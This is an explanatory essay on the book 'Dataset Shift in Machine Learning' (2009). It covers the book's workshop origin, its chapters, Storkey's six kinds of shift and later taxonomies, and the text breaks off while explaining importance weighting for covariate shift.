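# Dataset Shift in Machine Learning (MIT Press, 2009) as a teaching text

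## The book, its origin and its basic terms

*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) is a collection of eleven chapters about using predictive models on data that differ from their training data. Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela, Masashi Sugiyama, Anton Schwaighofer and Neil Lawrence edited it for MIT Press. A machine learning system fits a model to examples and then applies it to new cases. Textbook methods assume that the examples and the new cases come from the same probability distribution, but in practice they often don't.

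The editors' first example, in the preface, is a sophisticated email spam filter that takes a few years to develop. Spammers keep changing their messages during that time. When the filter goes into service, the spam people receive may look quite different from the spam in the training data, and the filter may let it through. This can happen even if the code has no bugs and the filter fits the old mail very well.

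### The terms, with one small table

Suppose the filter's only input, x, is whether an email contains a link. The output, y, is the label, either spam or legitimate. The invented figures below describe 1,000 emails from when the developers built the filter (training) and 1,000 from when people use it (test).

| Email | Training: spam | Training: legitimate | Test: spam | Test: legitimate | Chance of spam, both times | Importance weight |
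|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a link | 320 | 80 | 560 | 140 | 80% | 1.75 |
| Without a link | 60 | 540 | 30 | 270 | 10% | 0.5 |
| All | 380 | 620 | 590 | 410 | | |

The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of input and label. In training, the combination "link and spam" has probability 0.32. Summing the joint distribution over the labels gives the marginal distribution of the inputs, p(x). In the example, 40% of the training emails have a link, compared with 70% of the test emails. The conditional distribution p(y|x) gives the probability of each label for a given input. Of the 400 training emails with a link, 320 are spam, so p(spam|link) is 0.8. Since p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x), the joint distribution can change through either factor or both.

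Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distributions of inputs x and outputs y in training and test. Covariate shift is the special case in which p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. The table shows an example in which links have become more common, but emails with links are as likely to be spam as before, and so are emails without them. The overall share of spam has still risen from 38% to 59%, even though only the distribution of inputs has changed, because more of the mail is now of the kind that tends to be spam.

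Statisticians call an input a "covariate." Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who contributed to two of the chapters, recalls in the book's closing comments that he came up with "covariate shift" because he needed a title for a paper, published in 2000. Years later, the statistician Shun-ichi Amari asked him at a workshop why it was called that, and Shimodaira took the question as a sign that the name was not self-explanatory.

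The editors don't specify which kind of shift affects the spam filter in their preface. If spammers send more mail of a sort that was rare in the training data, that is covariate shift, and the filter's only problem is that it has seen few examples of such mail. If they start writing messages that look just like a bank's genuine notices, a message with the same words now has a different probability of being spam. This means p(y|x) has changed (later writers call this concept shift), and what the filter learned is now wrong. In the first chapter, Amos Storkey distinguishes six kinds of shift.

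The last column of the table holds the importance weight, the ratio of test density to training density at an input. For emails with a link it is 0.70/0.40 = 1.75, and for the others 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. Several chapters use such weights to adjust how much each training example counts.

Capacity is how wide a range of relations a model family can fit. A model is misspecified if no member of its family equals the true relation, usually because the family is too simple. A filter that stores one spam probability for emails with a link and another for emails without is not misspecified, because it can represent the true rates of 80% and 10% exactly. If it flags every email with a spam probability above 50%, it misclassifies 14% of the old mail and 17% of the new, and no filter that uses only the link could do better on either.

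A simpler filter assigns the same spam probability to every email. This model family has very low capacity and is misspecified. When fitted to the old mail, the filter settles on 38%, flags nothing, and misclassifies 59% of the new mail. If it had been fitted to the new mail, it would have settled on 59%, flagged everything, and misclassified 41%. Under the same covariate shift, the best setting for the earlier filter stays the same, while the best setting for this one changes from flagging nothing to flagging everything. Much of the book is an argument over how far this contrast applies to real models and limited data.

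### From the workshop to the paperback

The book began as a one-day workshop at the 2006 Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS, now called NeurIPS). NeurIPS's *2006 Workshops* (2006) lists it for Saturday, December 9, in Whistler, British Columbia, with six hours of sessions. Its four organizers later edited the book. By the time it appeared, Quiñonero-Candela and Schwaighofer were in the online services and advertising group at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, Sugiyama was at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, and Lawrence was at the University of Manchester.

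The workshop *Learning when test and training inputs have different distributions* was about covariate shift, which is narrower than the dataset shift of the book's title. The organizers wrote in their abstract that people "very often" face this situation, in which p(y|x) is the same in training and test but p(x) differs. Their example was a designed experiment, where the researcher picks the training inputs in a way that has little to do with how the test inputs will later arise. They wanted to find out when it helps to address the difference explicitly, and how best to do so. The book is about dataset shift in general, but five of its eleven chapters, filling about half its pages, are in a part called "Algorithms for Covariate Shift."

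Not every attendee accepted the premise. Hal Daumé III, a researcher in natural language processing, described the day in a blog post, *Learning when test and train inputs have different distributions* (2007). He wrote that both p(x) and p(y|x) were changing in the problems he came across, though he hoped not by too much. He thought people were starting to understand the problem theoretically, but the practical results had not convinced him because, with one exception, they came from "unrealistic datasets". He thought there was enough real data to make artificial data unnecessary. Daumé was writing from memory, without the list of papers, so his post is only one attendee's impression.

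The book's experiments partly answer his objection. In chapter 10, for instance, Amir Globerson and his coauthors delete pixels at random from images of handwritten digits, which is the sort of artificial shift he disliked. But they also train a spam filter on 4,000 emails from one inbox and test it on 7,500 emails from three other inboxes, without altering the test data. Their method, designed to withstand the loss of the most useful words, classified 86.6% of the test emails correctly. The figure for a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the period, was 77.2%.

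Most of the chapter authors had spoken at the workshop or attended it, and some chapters clearly grew out of the talks. Storkey's talk, *When Training and Test Distributions are Different* (2007), had nearly the same title as his chapter. Smola's talk, *Using features of probability distributions to achieve covariate shift* (2007), was on a subject close to that of chapter 8, which he coauthored. The main conference that year also included papers on the topic. *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (Huang, Gretton and colleagues, 2006), a forerunner of chapter 8, presented a way to compute weights by matching the training and test sets without estimating either distribution. *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift* (Sugiyama and Storkey, 2006) presented a Bayesian treatment for regression, and Storkey returns to that line of work at the end of chapter 1.

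MIT Press published the collection in its Neural Information Processing series, which turned selected NIPS workshops into books. In their foreword, the series editors, Michael Jordan and Thomas Dietterich, describe the workshops as a place for work in progress and say that organizers build the resulting collections around "pedagogical introductory chapters." This description is the basis for calling the book a teaching text, and it applies more to the opening chapters than to the whole book.

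The editors dated their preface to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* July 15, 2008, and the hardback went on sale that December with a 2009 copyright date. A paperback came out on June 7, 2022, and its trade listing gives college and higher education as one of its target groups. The paperback has the same page count and description as the hardback, so it looks like a reprint rather than a revision. The publisher's blurb for it still says that dataset shift has received relatively little attention "until recently."

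### What is in it

| Part | Chapter | Authors | Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Introduction | 1 | Storkey | Sorts the ways training and test data can differ, with a causal model for each |
| | 2 | Corfield | Connects dataset shift to the philosophical problem of induction |
| II. Theory | 3 | Hein | Works out when biased selection of training cases leaves the best possible classifier unchanged |
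| | 4 | Hansen | Analyzes when unlabeled test inputs can improve Bayesian predictions |
| | 5 | Ben-David | Bounds the error when a choice of features makes training and test data look alike |
| III. Algorithms | 6 | Kanamori, Shimodaira | Corrects misspecified models by weighting, and controls the extra variance this brings |
| | 7 | Sugiyama, Rubens, Müller | Selects models, and the inputs to label, with error estimates tied to the training inputs at hand |
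| | 8 | Gretton, Smola, Huang, Schmittfull, Borgwardt, Schölkopf | Computes importance weights without estimating densities |
| | 9 | Bickel, Brückner, Scheffer | Learns the weights and the classifier in a single optimization |
| | 10 | Globerson, Teo, Smola, Roweis | Trains a classifier against an opponent who deletes its most useful features |
| IV. Discussion | 11 | Shimodaira, Sugiyama, Storkey, Gretton, Ben-David | Five short personal statements |

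In the preface, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues name three themes that recur across these chapters. The first is whether a model with enough capacity, or one that matches the true relation, escapes the effects of dataset shift. Hein, Hansen and four of the five contributors to chapter 11 discuss this question.

Another theme is the search for projections, which trim or re-describe the inputs so that training and test data look more alike while the label stays predictable. David Corfield, a philosopher, imagines a digit-recognition task in which the top left pixel is dark in 80% of the training images and 20% of the test images. If that pixel has no bearing on the digit, dropping it removes the shift without making the digit harder to predict. He adds that similarity can't be the only goal, since a projection that maps every image to the same point would make the two distributions identical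 but leave nothing to predict from.

The remaining theme is reweighting, which concerns two standard tools, likelihood and cross-validation. Likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to the observed data, and fitting a model often means maximizing it. Cross-validation estimates a model's error by holding back some of the training data and testing on it. Under covariate shift, both can mislead when the model is misspecified, because both rely on the training inputs being typical of the test inputs. The editors ask whether new versions that use importance weights can be made robust.

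### What kind of teaching text it is

The book is a collection by researchers, mostly for readers who can already follow a research paper. Storkey's chapter comes closest to what the series foreword promises. He calls it an illustrative introduction and doesn't attempt a systematic survey, but several of his examples use Gaussian processes, a flexible regression method, and he refers readers who don't know them to a separate textbook. The contents list includes an appendix of proofs for chapter 8 but no exercises or code, so a lecturer has to supply both.

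The chapters share a twelve-page bibliography, three pages of notation and an index, but the notation is only partly uniform. Storkey uses v for the variable that records whether a case entered the training data and s for the source the case came from. Two chapters later, Hein uses s for entry into the training data, though he provides a small dictionary to translate his symbols into those of the other chapters. Chapter 11 makes up the whole of the part called "Discussion," but its five contributors wrote without seeing one another's comments, and according to the introductory note the result "is not a discussion." The contributors still disagree, which makes these few pages useful in a seminar.

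Readers who want a continuous treatment of covariate shift alone can instead use *Machine learning in non-stationary environments* (Sugiyama and Kawanabe, 2012), a full-length introduction also published by MIT Press. Lecturers have continued to assign the 2009 collection. For example, Weimer (2019) assigned it in *Dataset Shifts in Autonomous Systems*, for a course on safe autonomy at the University of Pennsylvania.

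Journal reviews of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), if any exist, are hard to find. On Goodreads, a reader named Xianshun Chen wrote in January 2021 that he had hoped for practical ways to detect and handle shift. He complained of needless jargon, typos and loosely connected chapters, some of them apparently just "philosophical." This is only one reader's opinion, but parts of it are easy to check. The chapters are loosely connected. His complaint that the book lacks practical examples is too harsh, since part III includes experiments on spam filtering, text classification and land mine detection. He is right that the book offers little on detecting shift. No chapter is devoted to it, and Storkey's section on how to tell whether any shift has occurred takes up less than a page. Storkey mainly advises getting some labeled data from the place where the model will be used and checking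 for shift there.

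## Storkey's classification of how training and test data differ

Storkey's chapter begins with three invented cases. A camera company wants to sell its pattern recognition software for use on other cameras. Politicians in one country want to copy another country's measure against underage drinking. A consultancy sells network intrusion detection software that it built from four-year-old data. In each case, something may have changed since the data was collected, and the right response depends on what changed. Storkey's list of six kinds of shift tries to cover the usual possibilities.

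### Why the cause of a shift matters

The joint distribution can be factorized as p(y|x) p(x) or as p(x|y) p(y). A conditional model learns only p(y|x) and ignores how often each input occurs. This works well for ordinary prediction, because the input is always given and modeling p(x) would be wasted effort. Storkey calls a model generative if it covers all the variables.

If the distribution stays the same, a model's factorization doesn't have to follow the order in which the data arose. Diseases cause symptoms, but a model that predicts disease from symptoms can still do well in a stable population. The order matters once there is a shift. Storkey treats a shift as an intervention on one part of the data-generating process that leaves the rest unchanged. If the process runs from x to y and p(x) changes, p(y|x) stays the same. If it runs from y to x and p(y) changes, p(y|x) changes too,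 because it depends on both p(x|y) and p(y) through Bayes' rule. A conditional model fitted to the old data is then wrong, even if it did well on held-out old data. Storkey therefore gives each kind of shift its own causal graph and darkens the part that differs between training and test.

### Changes in how often inputs or labels occur

In simple covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. Storkey's example is predicting whether people will have lung cancer in five years (y) from their recent smoking habits (x). Future cancer can't cause present smoking, so causation runs from x to y. A public smoking ban then changes how much people smoke, but not the risk for a person with given habits. In a footnote, Storkey sets aside passive smoking and possible confounding factors. He recommends keeping the old p(y|x) because he thinks covariate shift requires no new model, a position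 the book debates at length.

Prior probability shift has the factorization p(x|y) p(y), and only p(y) changes. Here the example is a naive Bayes spam filter, which stores how often each word occurs in spam and in other mail, and combines these figures with the overall share of spam. Suppose a certain message pattern has probability 0.08 in spam and 0.02 in other mail. If half the mail is spam, Bayes' rule gives

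p(spam|pattern) = (0.08 × 0.5) / (0.08 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.80.

Now suppose someone installs the filter on an inbox where only a tenth of the mail is spam, though spam and other mail each look the same as before. The result is

p(spam|pattern) = (0.08 × 0.1) / (0.08 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) = 0.008 / 0.026 ≈ 0.31.

The same message was probably spam and is now probably legitimate, although the way people write has not changed. A conditional model that had learned 0.80 directly would be badly wrong. A filter that stores p(x|y) and p(y) separately needs only the new p(y), and Storkey's remedy is to substitute it when the new label frequencies are available.

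The class proportions in the test data are often unknown, but they can be estimated without labels. Suppose a pattern appears in 8% of spam and 2% of other mail, and these rates stay the same when the share of spam changes. If π is the share of spam, the pattern should appear in a fraction 0.08π + 0.02(1 − π) = 0.02 + 0.06π of all mail. At the old spam rate of 50%, that is 5%. If the pattern appears in 2.6% of the new mail, then 0.02 + 0.06π = 0.026, so π = 0.10.

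This calculation treats the 2.6% as exact. If it came from 26 emails out of 1,000, its standard error would be about half a percentage point, which becomes about 8 points in the spam rate after dividing by 0.06. The true rate could then easily be 2% or 20%. Storkey accounts for this uncertainty by starting with a prior distribution over possible spam rates, updating it on all the test inputs, and averaging the predictions for the different rates according to their posterior probabilities. A real filter would also use many patterns at once, which narrows the range of plausible rates. Any mixture of the old spam and the old legitimate mail would contain the pattern between 2% and 8% of the time, so a frequency well outside that range means that p(x|y) has changed, contrary to the assumption.

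### Changes in which cases enter the data

Sample selection bias adds a step between the population and the training data. Storkey represents this step by a variable v, which is 1 if a case enters the training data and 0 if it doesn't. A street survey tends to miss people with poor mobility. A survey in a train station catches more leisure travelers than hurried commuters. Data cleaning can also introduce the bias, because people who discard illegible handwritten characters may discard some characters more often than others.

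His most instructive example is regression to the mean. Health officials pick the regions with the worst rates of some illness, introduce countermeasures there, and see the rates fall. But illness rates fluctuate at random, and the rates in these regions were partly high by chance. The officials are therefore judging the countermeasures on the regions most likely to improve, where rates would probably have fallen anyway.

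The selection has to depend on y. If it depends only on x, Storkey classes the result as simple covariate shift. The distribution of the training data is

p(x, y|v=1) = p(v=1|x, y) p(y|x) p(x) / p(v=1),

while the test data follow p(y|x) p(x). Equation 1.13 in the book omits the division by p(v=1), the overall share of cases that enter. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and an archive keeps every legitimate email but only one spam message in five. The right-hand side as printed then gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for spam and 0.5 for the rest, which add up to 0.6. Dividing by 0.6 gives the correct training shares, one sixth and five sixths. The slip is harmless if one only compares labels at a given input, because the constant cancels, but a lecturer should correct it before students try to use the equation as a probability distribution.

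Dealing with selection bias requires modeling the selection along with the outcome. Storkey traces this approach to the economist James Heckman, whose method from the 1970s allows the unexplained parts of the outcome and the selection to be correlated.

Storkey treats imbalanced data as selection bias that the modeler introduces on purpose. When one label is rare, as with loan defaults, a dataset with enough rare cases may be too large to process, so modelers discard most of the common ones. The selection depends only on the label, and the modeler knows the rates. To correct a model of the form p(x|y) p(y), the modeler only has to restore the true p(y). For a conditional model, Storkey weights each output probability by the reciprocal of the known bias and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the inbox example, a tenth of the mail is spam. If the modeler keeps all the spam but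 only one ninth of the rest, half the training set is spam, and a conditional model learns a spam probability of 0.80 for the message pattern. Weighting the other 0.20 by 9 gives 1.8, and 0.8 / (0.8 + 1.8) is 0.31, as before.

Many practitioners skip this correction, and their classifiers can seem to do better without it. Storkey's explanation is that some errors are worse than others. In the example, an uncorrected filter that flags anything above 50% is actually flagging every message whose true chance of being spam is above 10%. That makes sense only if letting one spam message through is nine times as bad as losing a legitimate email, and most people would say the reverse. The uncorrected classifier might be about right for predicting emergencies, where catching one more real case is worth several false alarms. But it would be right by luck, and it would be better to state openly how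 bad each kind of error is.

### Changes in measurement and in the mix of sources

Domain shift is a change in how the inputs are measured or described. Storkey assumes an underlying quantity x₀ that nobody observes. The label depends on it through p(y|x₀), which stays fixed, while the recorded input is x = f(x₀), and f changes. Inflation, new units of measurement and different lighting are all examples. A borrower with an income of 30,000 is poorer after a decade of inflation, so the same recorded x goes with a higher risk of default. (The caption to the book's figure is confusing here, since it describes p(y|x₀) both as unchanged and as changing. The second one should be p(y|x).)

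The remedy is to estimate f and undo it. Storkey's example is gamma correction, which adjusts the brightness of a photograph along a curve with a single parameter. Given two photographs of a similar scene from different cameras, one can choose the parameter that makes their distributions of pixel brightness match as closely as possible. This requires no labels, but the scenes must be similar, because the procedure would also brighten a photograph of a scene that really was darker.

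Source component shift may be the most common kind, in Storkey's opinion. The data come from several sources, each with its own characteristics, and the proportions change. A retailer's goods come from different factories as its supply chain changes, and a university's network traffic varies over the year as groups of students come and go. He distinguishes three subtypes:

- In mixture component shift, every case comes from one source s, which the data don't record. The joint distribution is the sum over sources of p(x, y|s) p(s), and p(s) changes. Suppose two factories make lamps that look identical, with fault rates of 1% and 5%. A shop that buys equally from both will find that 3% of its lamps are faulty. If it later buys 90% from the second factory, the figure rises to 4.6%, although neither factory has changed.
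- In factor component shift, several influences act on every case. The joint distribution is proportional to exp(Σₖ αₖΦₖ(x, y)), where Φₖ is the form of an influence and αₖ is its strength. The forms stay the same and the strengths change.
- In mixing component shift, each observation is already an average over many draws from the sources, as in a district's average income. The output is then roughly Gaussian, with a mean that weights each source's mean by that source's share at the given x. (Equation 1.18, which gives this distribution, lacks the factor −½ in its exponent.)

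In all three, one has to separate the sources and estimate how much each contributes to the test data. How hard this is depends on what one already knows about the sources. Storkey points out that in the first subtype, sources that are easy to tell apart by their inputs hardly overlap, so there is only one source at any given input and the shift does little damage. Modeling the shift therefore helps most where the sources are hard to separate.

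For mixture component shift, Storkey develops a full model based on Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts the output at a new input from the outputs at similar inputs, and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The model assumes two sources of data, each with its own Gaussian process relating x to y and its own bell-shaped clusters of inputs. Both contribute to the training data, but only the first appears in the test data. Since the source of each training point is unknown, the algorithm assigns each point a "responsibility" for each source, which is the estimated probability that the source produced it. The algorithm then alternates between two steps. First it refits the clusters, using the test inputs as well, and refits both Gaussian processes, dividing the noise variance at each point by the point's responsibility for that source. A point with a responsibility of 0.1 counts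 as ten times as noisy and has little influence on that source's curve. Then it recomputes the responsibilities from the new curves and clusters. When the values settle, the first source's Gaussian process makes the test predictions. The chapter contains no experiment with this model, and Storkey admits that it can settle on a poor solution, that the number of clusters is hard to choose, and that it may do worse than an ordinary Gaussian process when there is no shift.

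### Where the kinds overlap, and one that is missing

Several of the six kinds are special cases of others. Imbalanced data is selection bias by design, and it is also prior probability shift with a known change. Prior probability shift is mixture component shift in which the source is the label. Storkey also shows how to convert selection bias into source component shift by grouping cases with the same chance of entering the training data and treating each group as a source. Each source's share of the training data is then proportional to its share of the test data times its chance of entering. In the email archive, the two sources are spam, with a chance of 0.2, and other mail, with a chance of 1. Each makes up half of the population, so spam makes up one sixth of the training data and other mail five sixths, as before.

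Storkey doesn't find this conversion very natural, and he keeps the two kinds apart because one is a change in causes and the other a change in the measurement process. The distinction is reasonable, but the same pair of distributions can belong to either kind, so a reader can't always classify them without knowing how the data were collected.

Storkey has no separate category for a change in p(y|x) because p(y|x) generally changes in five of the six kinds, all except simple covariate shift, and each needs a different remedy. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, make the same point with a fictional example. A model for predicting sepsis works at one hospital and fails at another, where the inputs have a different distribution. The researchers try importance weights, but these hardly help because the second hospital uses different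 monitoring equipment and the model needs calibrated measurements. In Storkey's terms, the researchers treated a domain shift as a covariate shift. Butler and colleagues object that the usual statistical types are "agnostic to causal structure," which is a fair criticism of many later lists but not of Storkey's, which they don't cite.

The classification still has a gap. If cigarettes became less harmful while people smoked as much as before, the relation between smoking and cancer would change, and none of the six kinds covers that. Storkey doesn't explain the omission. It is probably because he mostly considers labeled training data together with unlabeled test data, and such a change can't be detected from those data. He questions this setting himself at the end of the chapter.

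An experiment in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows this with tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on many tables and can then make predictions for a new one. In one condition, the researchers changed the proportions of the labels in the test data. A detector that looked only at the inputs picked up the change strongly on seven of ten datasets, with scores of 0.92 to 1.00. It missed the change on two datasets where the inputs for different labels overlapped heavily. In the other condition, the researchers swapped the labels but left the inputs unchanged. Accuracy collapsed, yet the detector scored no higher than it did with no shift. No detector could have found this shift without labels, because the inputs were the same.

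Unlabeled data can reveal more about the cause of a shift if the possible causes are limited in advance. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) combined a measure based on a model's outputs with one based on image features to distinguish changes in disease prevalence from changes caused by the imaging equipment. With 500 test images, the method correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time and equipment shifts 89% of the time on average. When both occurred together, accuracy with 1,000 images was 100% on one dataset but 77% and 79% on two others. These results are encouraging for Storkey's program, but the method depends on the true cause being among those considered.

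Even the line between a changed p(x) and a changed p(y|x) can be unclear. Training data determine p(y|x) only for inputs that can occur in training. If the test data include other inputs, there is no definite answer to whether p(y|x) has changed for them. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) makes this point formally, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes a replacement measure of concept shift that stays well defined and can be estimated from finite samples.

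This helps to explain a disagreement about domain shift. The 2024 survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* takes the idea of a changed map f from the book but classes it as covariate shift because it affects x. That is a mistake in the example of incomes and inflation, since the same recorded income now corresponds to a different risk. It is easier to defend for medical images, because if every image from a new scanner has a texture that no old image had, the old and new inputs never coincide, and a single p(y|x) can cover both without contradiction. But calling this covariate shift doesn't make it easier to fix, because there are no training images with the new texture to weight more heavily.

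### How later authors revised the scheme

In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), Moreno-Torres and several colleagues found the same phenomenon under names such as "changing environments," "contrast mining" and "fracture points." They also found conflicting definitions of covariate shift, two of them in a single paper. They adopted the book's term, dataset shift, and tried to standardize the rest of the terminology. Moreno-Torres reprinted the paper in his doctoral thesis, *Dataset Shift in Classification* (2013).

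Their scheme separates X→Y problems, in which the input determines the label, from Y→X problems, in which the label determines the input, as when a disease produces symptoms. Covariate shift can occur only in X→Y problems, and prior probability shift only in Y→X problems. They add concept shift, noting that the book doesn't mention it. In an X→Y problem, this means that p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same, and in a Y→X problem, that p(x|y) changes while p(y) stays the same. Later usage mostly drops the requirement that p(x) or p(y) stay the same. Selection bias becomes a cause of shift instead of a kind of shift, and it can produce covariate shift, prior probability shift or concept shift, depending on what determines selection. The thesis also treats domain shift and source component shift as causes.

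This is tidier than Storkey's list, and it fills the gap. But Moreno-Torres and his colleagues set aside cases in which both factors change, arguing that these are rarer and so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve." That seems too pessimistic. Inflation changes both the distribution of recorded incomes and the risk at each income, but both changes have one cause, and Storkey's remedy of estimating f deals with it. It is also not obvious that such cases are rare, since Butler and colleagues consider them more common than not in healthcare.

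The causal direction can also be hard to determine. The 2012 paper classifies credit card fraud as an X→Y problem, because the user's behavior determines whether there is fraud. One could equally say that the strange purchases happen because a thief has the card, which would make it Y→X and allow different kinds of shift.

The paper also omits the factor missing from equation 1.13 when it gives the importance weight for selection that depends only on x. It gives the weight as 1/p(v=1|x), but the correct weight is p(v=1)/p(v=1|x). Here the omission doesn't change the ranking of models, but it does change the estimated error. If half of all loan applicants enter the training data, the estimate is twice as large as it should be.

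In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) focus on the direction of causation. Causal learning predicts an effect from its cause, such as cancer from smoking. Anticausal learning predicts a cause from its effects, such as disease from symptoms. They assume that the distribution of a cause and the mechanism that turns it into an effect are independent, meaning that neither contains information about the other. In causal learning, then, p(x) doesn't help estimate p(y|x), just as learning that fewer people smoke doesn't help estimate how dangerous smoking is. In anticausal learning p(x) can help, as in the spam calculation, where the frequency of a pattern in unlabeled mail was enough to work out the new p(y|x).

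This led them to predict that semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabeled inputs to the labeled training data, would be useless in causal problems but could work in anticausal ones. They found support for this in the reported results of three earlier studies. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Bernhard Schölkopf, a coauthor of the book's chapter 8, recalls that the work began with covariate shift. He and his colleagues expected causal mechanisms to stay the same when p(x) changed, then noticed that many classifiers predict causes from effects. If so, covariate shift is a doubtful default assumption for much of classification. In spam filtering and digit recognition, the writer's intention produces the input, so a change in p(x) may well come from a change in p(y), and p(y|x) will then change too.

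Prior probability shift is now better known as label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, define it in the same way, and their method generalizes the spam calculation by replacing the message pattern with the output of any existing classifier. The confusion matrix, estimated from labeled data, records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true label. Unlabeled test data show how often it gives each answer overall. Solving the linear equations that relate the two gives the new label frequencies. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate as long as the matrix is invertible. The message pattern was sufficient even though it is a very poor classifier, which catches 8% of spam and wrongly flags 2% of other mail. If both figures had been 5%, the pattern would have been equally frequent at every spam rate, and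 the equation would have had no unique solution.

*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) is closer to Storkey's remedy, since it puts a prior distribution on the label frequencies. Others have tried to handle changes in inputs and labels together, partly because critics find either assumption alone too narrow. In *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026), the ratio between two populations' joint distributions is the product of a weight that depends on x and a weight that depends on y. Holding the y weight constant gives covariate shift, and holding the x weight constant gives prior probability shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies the same product form in general and explains it as a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse.

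Surveys have settled on a shorter list than Storkey's. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for example, has covariate shift, label shift and concept shift, which is two of his six kinds plus the one he left out. But researchers keep coming back to causes. The newest taxonomy comes from Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, which appeared in September. They study data streams, where the distribution changes over time, and name five types of change:

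- exogenous drift, in the distribution of a variable that nothing else in the model causes
- endogenous drift, in the mechanism that produces some other variable
- target drift, in the mechanism that produces y
- confounder drift, in the distribution of a common cause of x and y
- structural drift, in which variables cause which.

They believe they are the first to define the sources of drift causally, and they cite neither Storkey nor the book. But their confounder drift is the same as his mixture component shift if we treat the unrecorded source as the common cause. The table gives a rough translation.

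| Storkey's kind | In the 2012 unifying view | Nearest type in the 2026 drift taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple covariate shift | Covariate shift | Exogenous drift |
| Prior probability shift | Prior probability shift | No separate name |
| Sample selection bias | A cause of shift | None |
| Imbalanced data | A cause of shift | None |
| Domain shift | A cause of shift | Endogenous drift |
| Source component shift | A cause of shift | Confounder drift |
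| None | Concept shift | Target drift |

Barboza and colleagues tested their types of drift on artificial streams of 20,000 cases, with a change every 2,000. When the inputs included no effects of y, target drift did not change the inputs, but it usually reduced the accuracy of a decision tree that kept learning from the stream. Confounder drift changed the inputs and also reduced accuracy, even though the mechanism behind y stayed the same. In one setup where the inputs included effects of y, target drift reduced accuracy only slightly because the tree could infer the label from those effects. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed the link from y to one of them. They warn that such patterns don't identify the cause of a real shift without further assumptions. Storkey's overlapping kinds of shift had already raised this difficulty.

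Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, cite the book and extend its approach to agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards. Like Storkey, they factorize a joint distribution and ask which part has changed. Their parts are the starting state, what the agent observes of the state, how its chosen policy turns into actions, how the environment responds, and the reward. Unlike Storkey, they also distinguish changes between training and use from changes while the agent is still learning. When they tested three standard algorithms in a simple grid world, the ranking depended on which part had changed. A method that copes with one kind of shift may therefore fail under another, so claims of robustness should name the kind. None of the earlier studies they selected had tested a change in what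 the agent observes, the counterpart of domain shift.

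## Correcting covariate shift by reweighting the training data

In simple covariate shift, p(y|x) is the same for the training and test data, but a misspecified model may still need correcting because it fits best where the training inputs are dense, and the test inputs may lie elsewhere. Chapters 6 to 9 present methods that give some training examples more weight than others. The methods differ mainly in where the weights come from and how far they rely on them.

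### Why weighting works, and where it can't

A loss ℓ(x, y) measures how bad a model's prediction at x is when the true output is y. The expected loss on the test data is

E_te[ℓ] = ∫∫ ℓ(x, y) p(y|x) p_te(x) dy dx.

Multiplying and dividing by the training density p_tr(x) gives

E_te[ℓ] = ∫∫ [p_te(x)/p_tr(x)] ℓ(x, y) p(y|x) p_tr(x) dy dx = E_tr[w(x) ℓ],

where w(x) = p_te(x)/p_tr(x) is the importance weight. For any fixed model, the average weighted loss on the training data is therefore an unbiased estimate of its loss on the test data.

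In the email example from the first section, a filter that flags nothing misses 320 old spam messages with a link and 60 without. Weighting these by 1.75 and 0.5 gives 320 × 1.75 + 60 × 0.5 = 590 out of 1,000, which equals the filter's 59% error on the new mail. The weighted error of a filter that flags everything also equals its error on the new mail, so a developer who compares the two filters by weighted error will choose the one that does better on the new mail.

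Besides covariate shift, the derivation requires the training density p_tr(x) to be positive wherever p_te(x) is, since otherwise the ratio doesn't exist. Suppose a tenth of the new messages consist of a single image without text, and none of the old ones do. Reweighting the old mail can't add such messages, so if the filter's error on the rest of the new mail is 17%, its overall error could be anything from 15.3% to 25.3%.

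### A straight line fitted to a cubic

In chapter 6, *Geometry of Covariate Shift with Applications to Active Learning*, Kanamori and Shimodaira (2009) explain the effect of weighting with an example from Shimodaira's earlier work. The true relation is y = −x + x³ plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.3. The training inputs are normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the test inputs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The model is a straight line, so it is misspecified.

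The curve falls between x = −0.58 and x = 0.58 and rises on both sides. Almost all the test inputs lie in the falling part, but about 44% of the training inputs lie to the right of it, where the curve climbs steeply. A line fitted without weights has to trade off errors in one region against errors in the other.

The chapter only plots the fitted lines, but one can calculate their limits as the sample grows. For normally distributed inputs, the slope of the best-fitting line equals the average slope of the curve. The curve's slope at x is −1 + 3x², and the average of x² is the squared mean plus the variance. For the training inputs, this gives a slope of −1 + 3(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. The average of y over the training inputs is 0, so the intercept is 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. Weighting makes the training inputs count as if they came from the test distribution. This reverses the sign of the slope,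 which becomes −1 + 3(0 + 0.09) = −0.73, and the intercept becomes 0.

| Weights | Slope | Intercept | Squared error on test inputs | Squared error on training inputs | 100 points are worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
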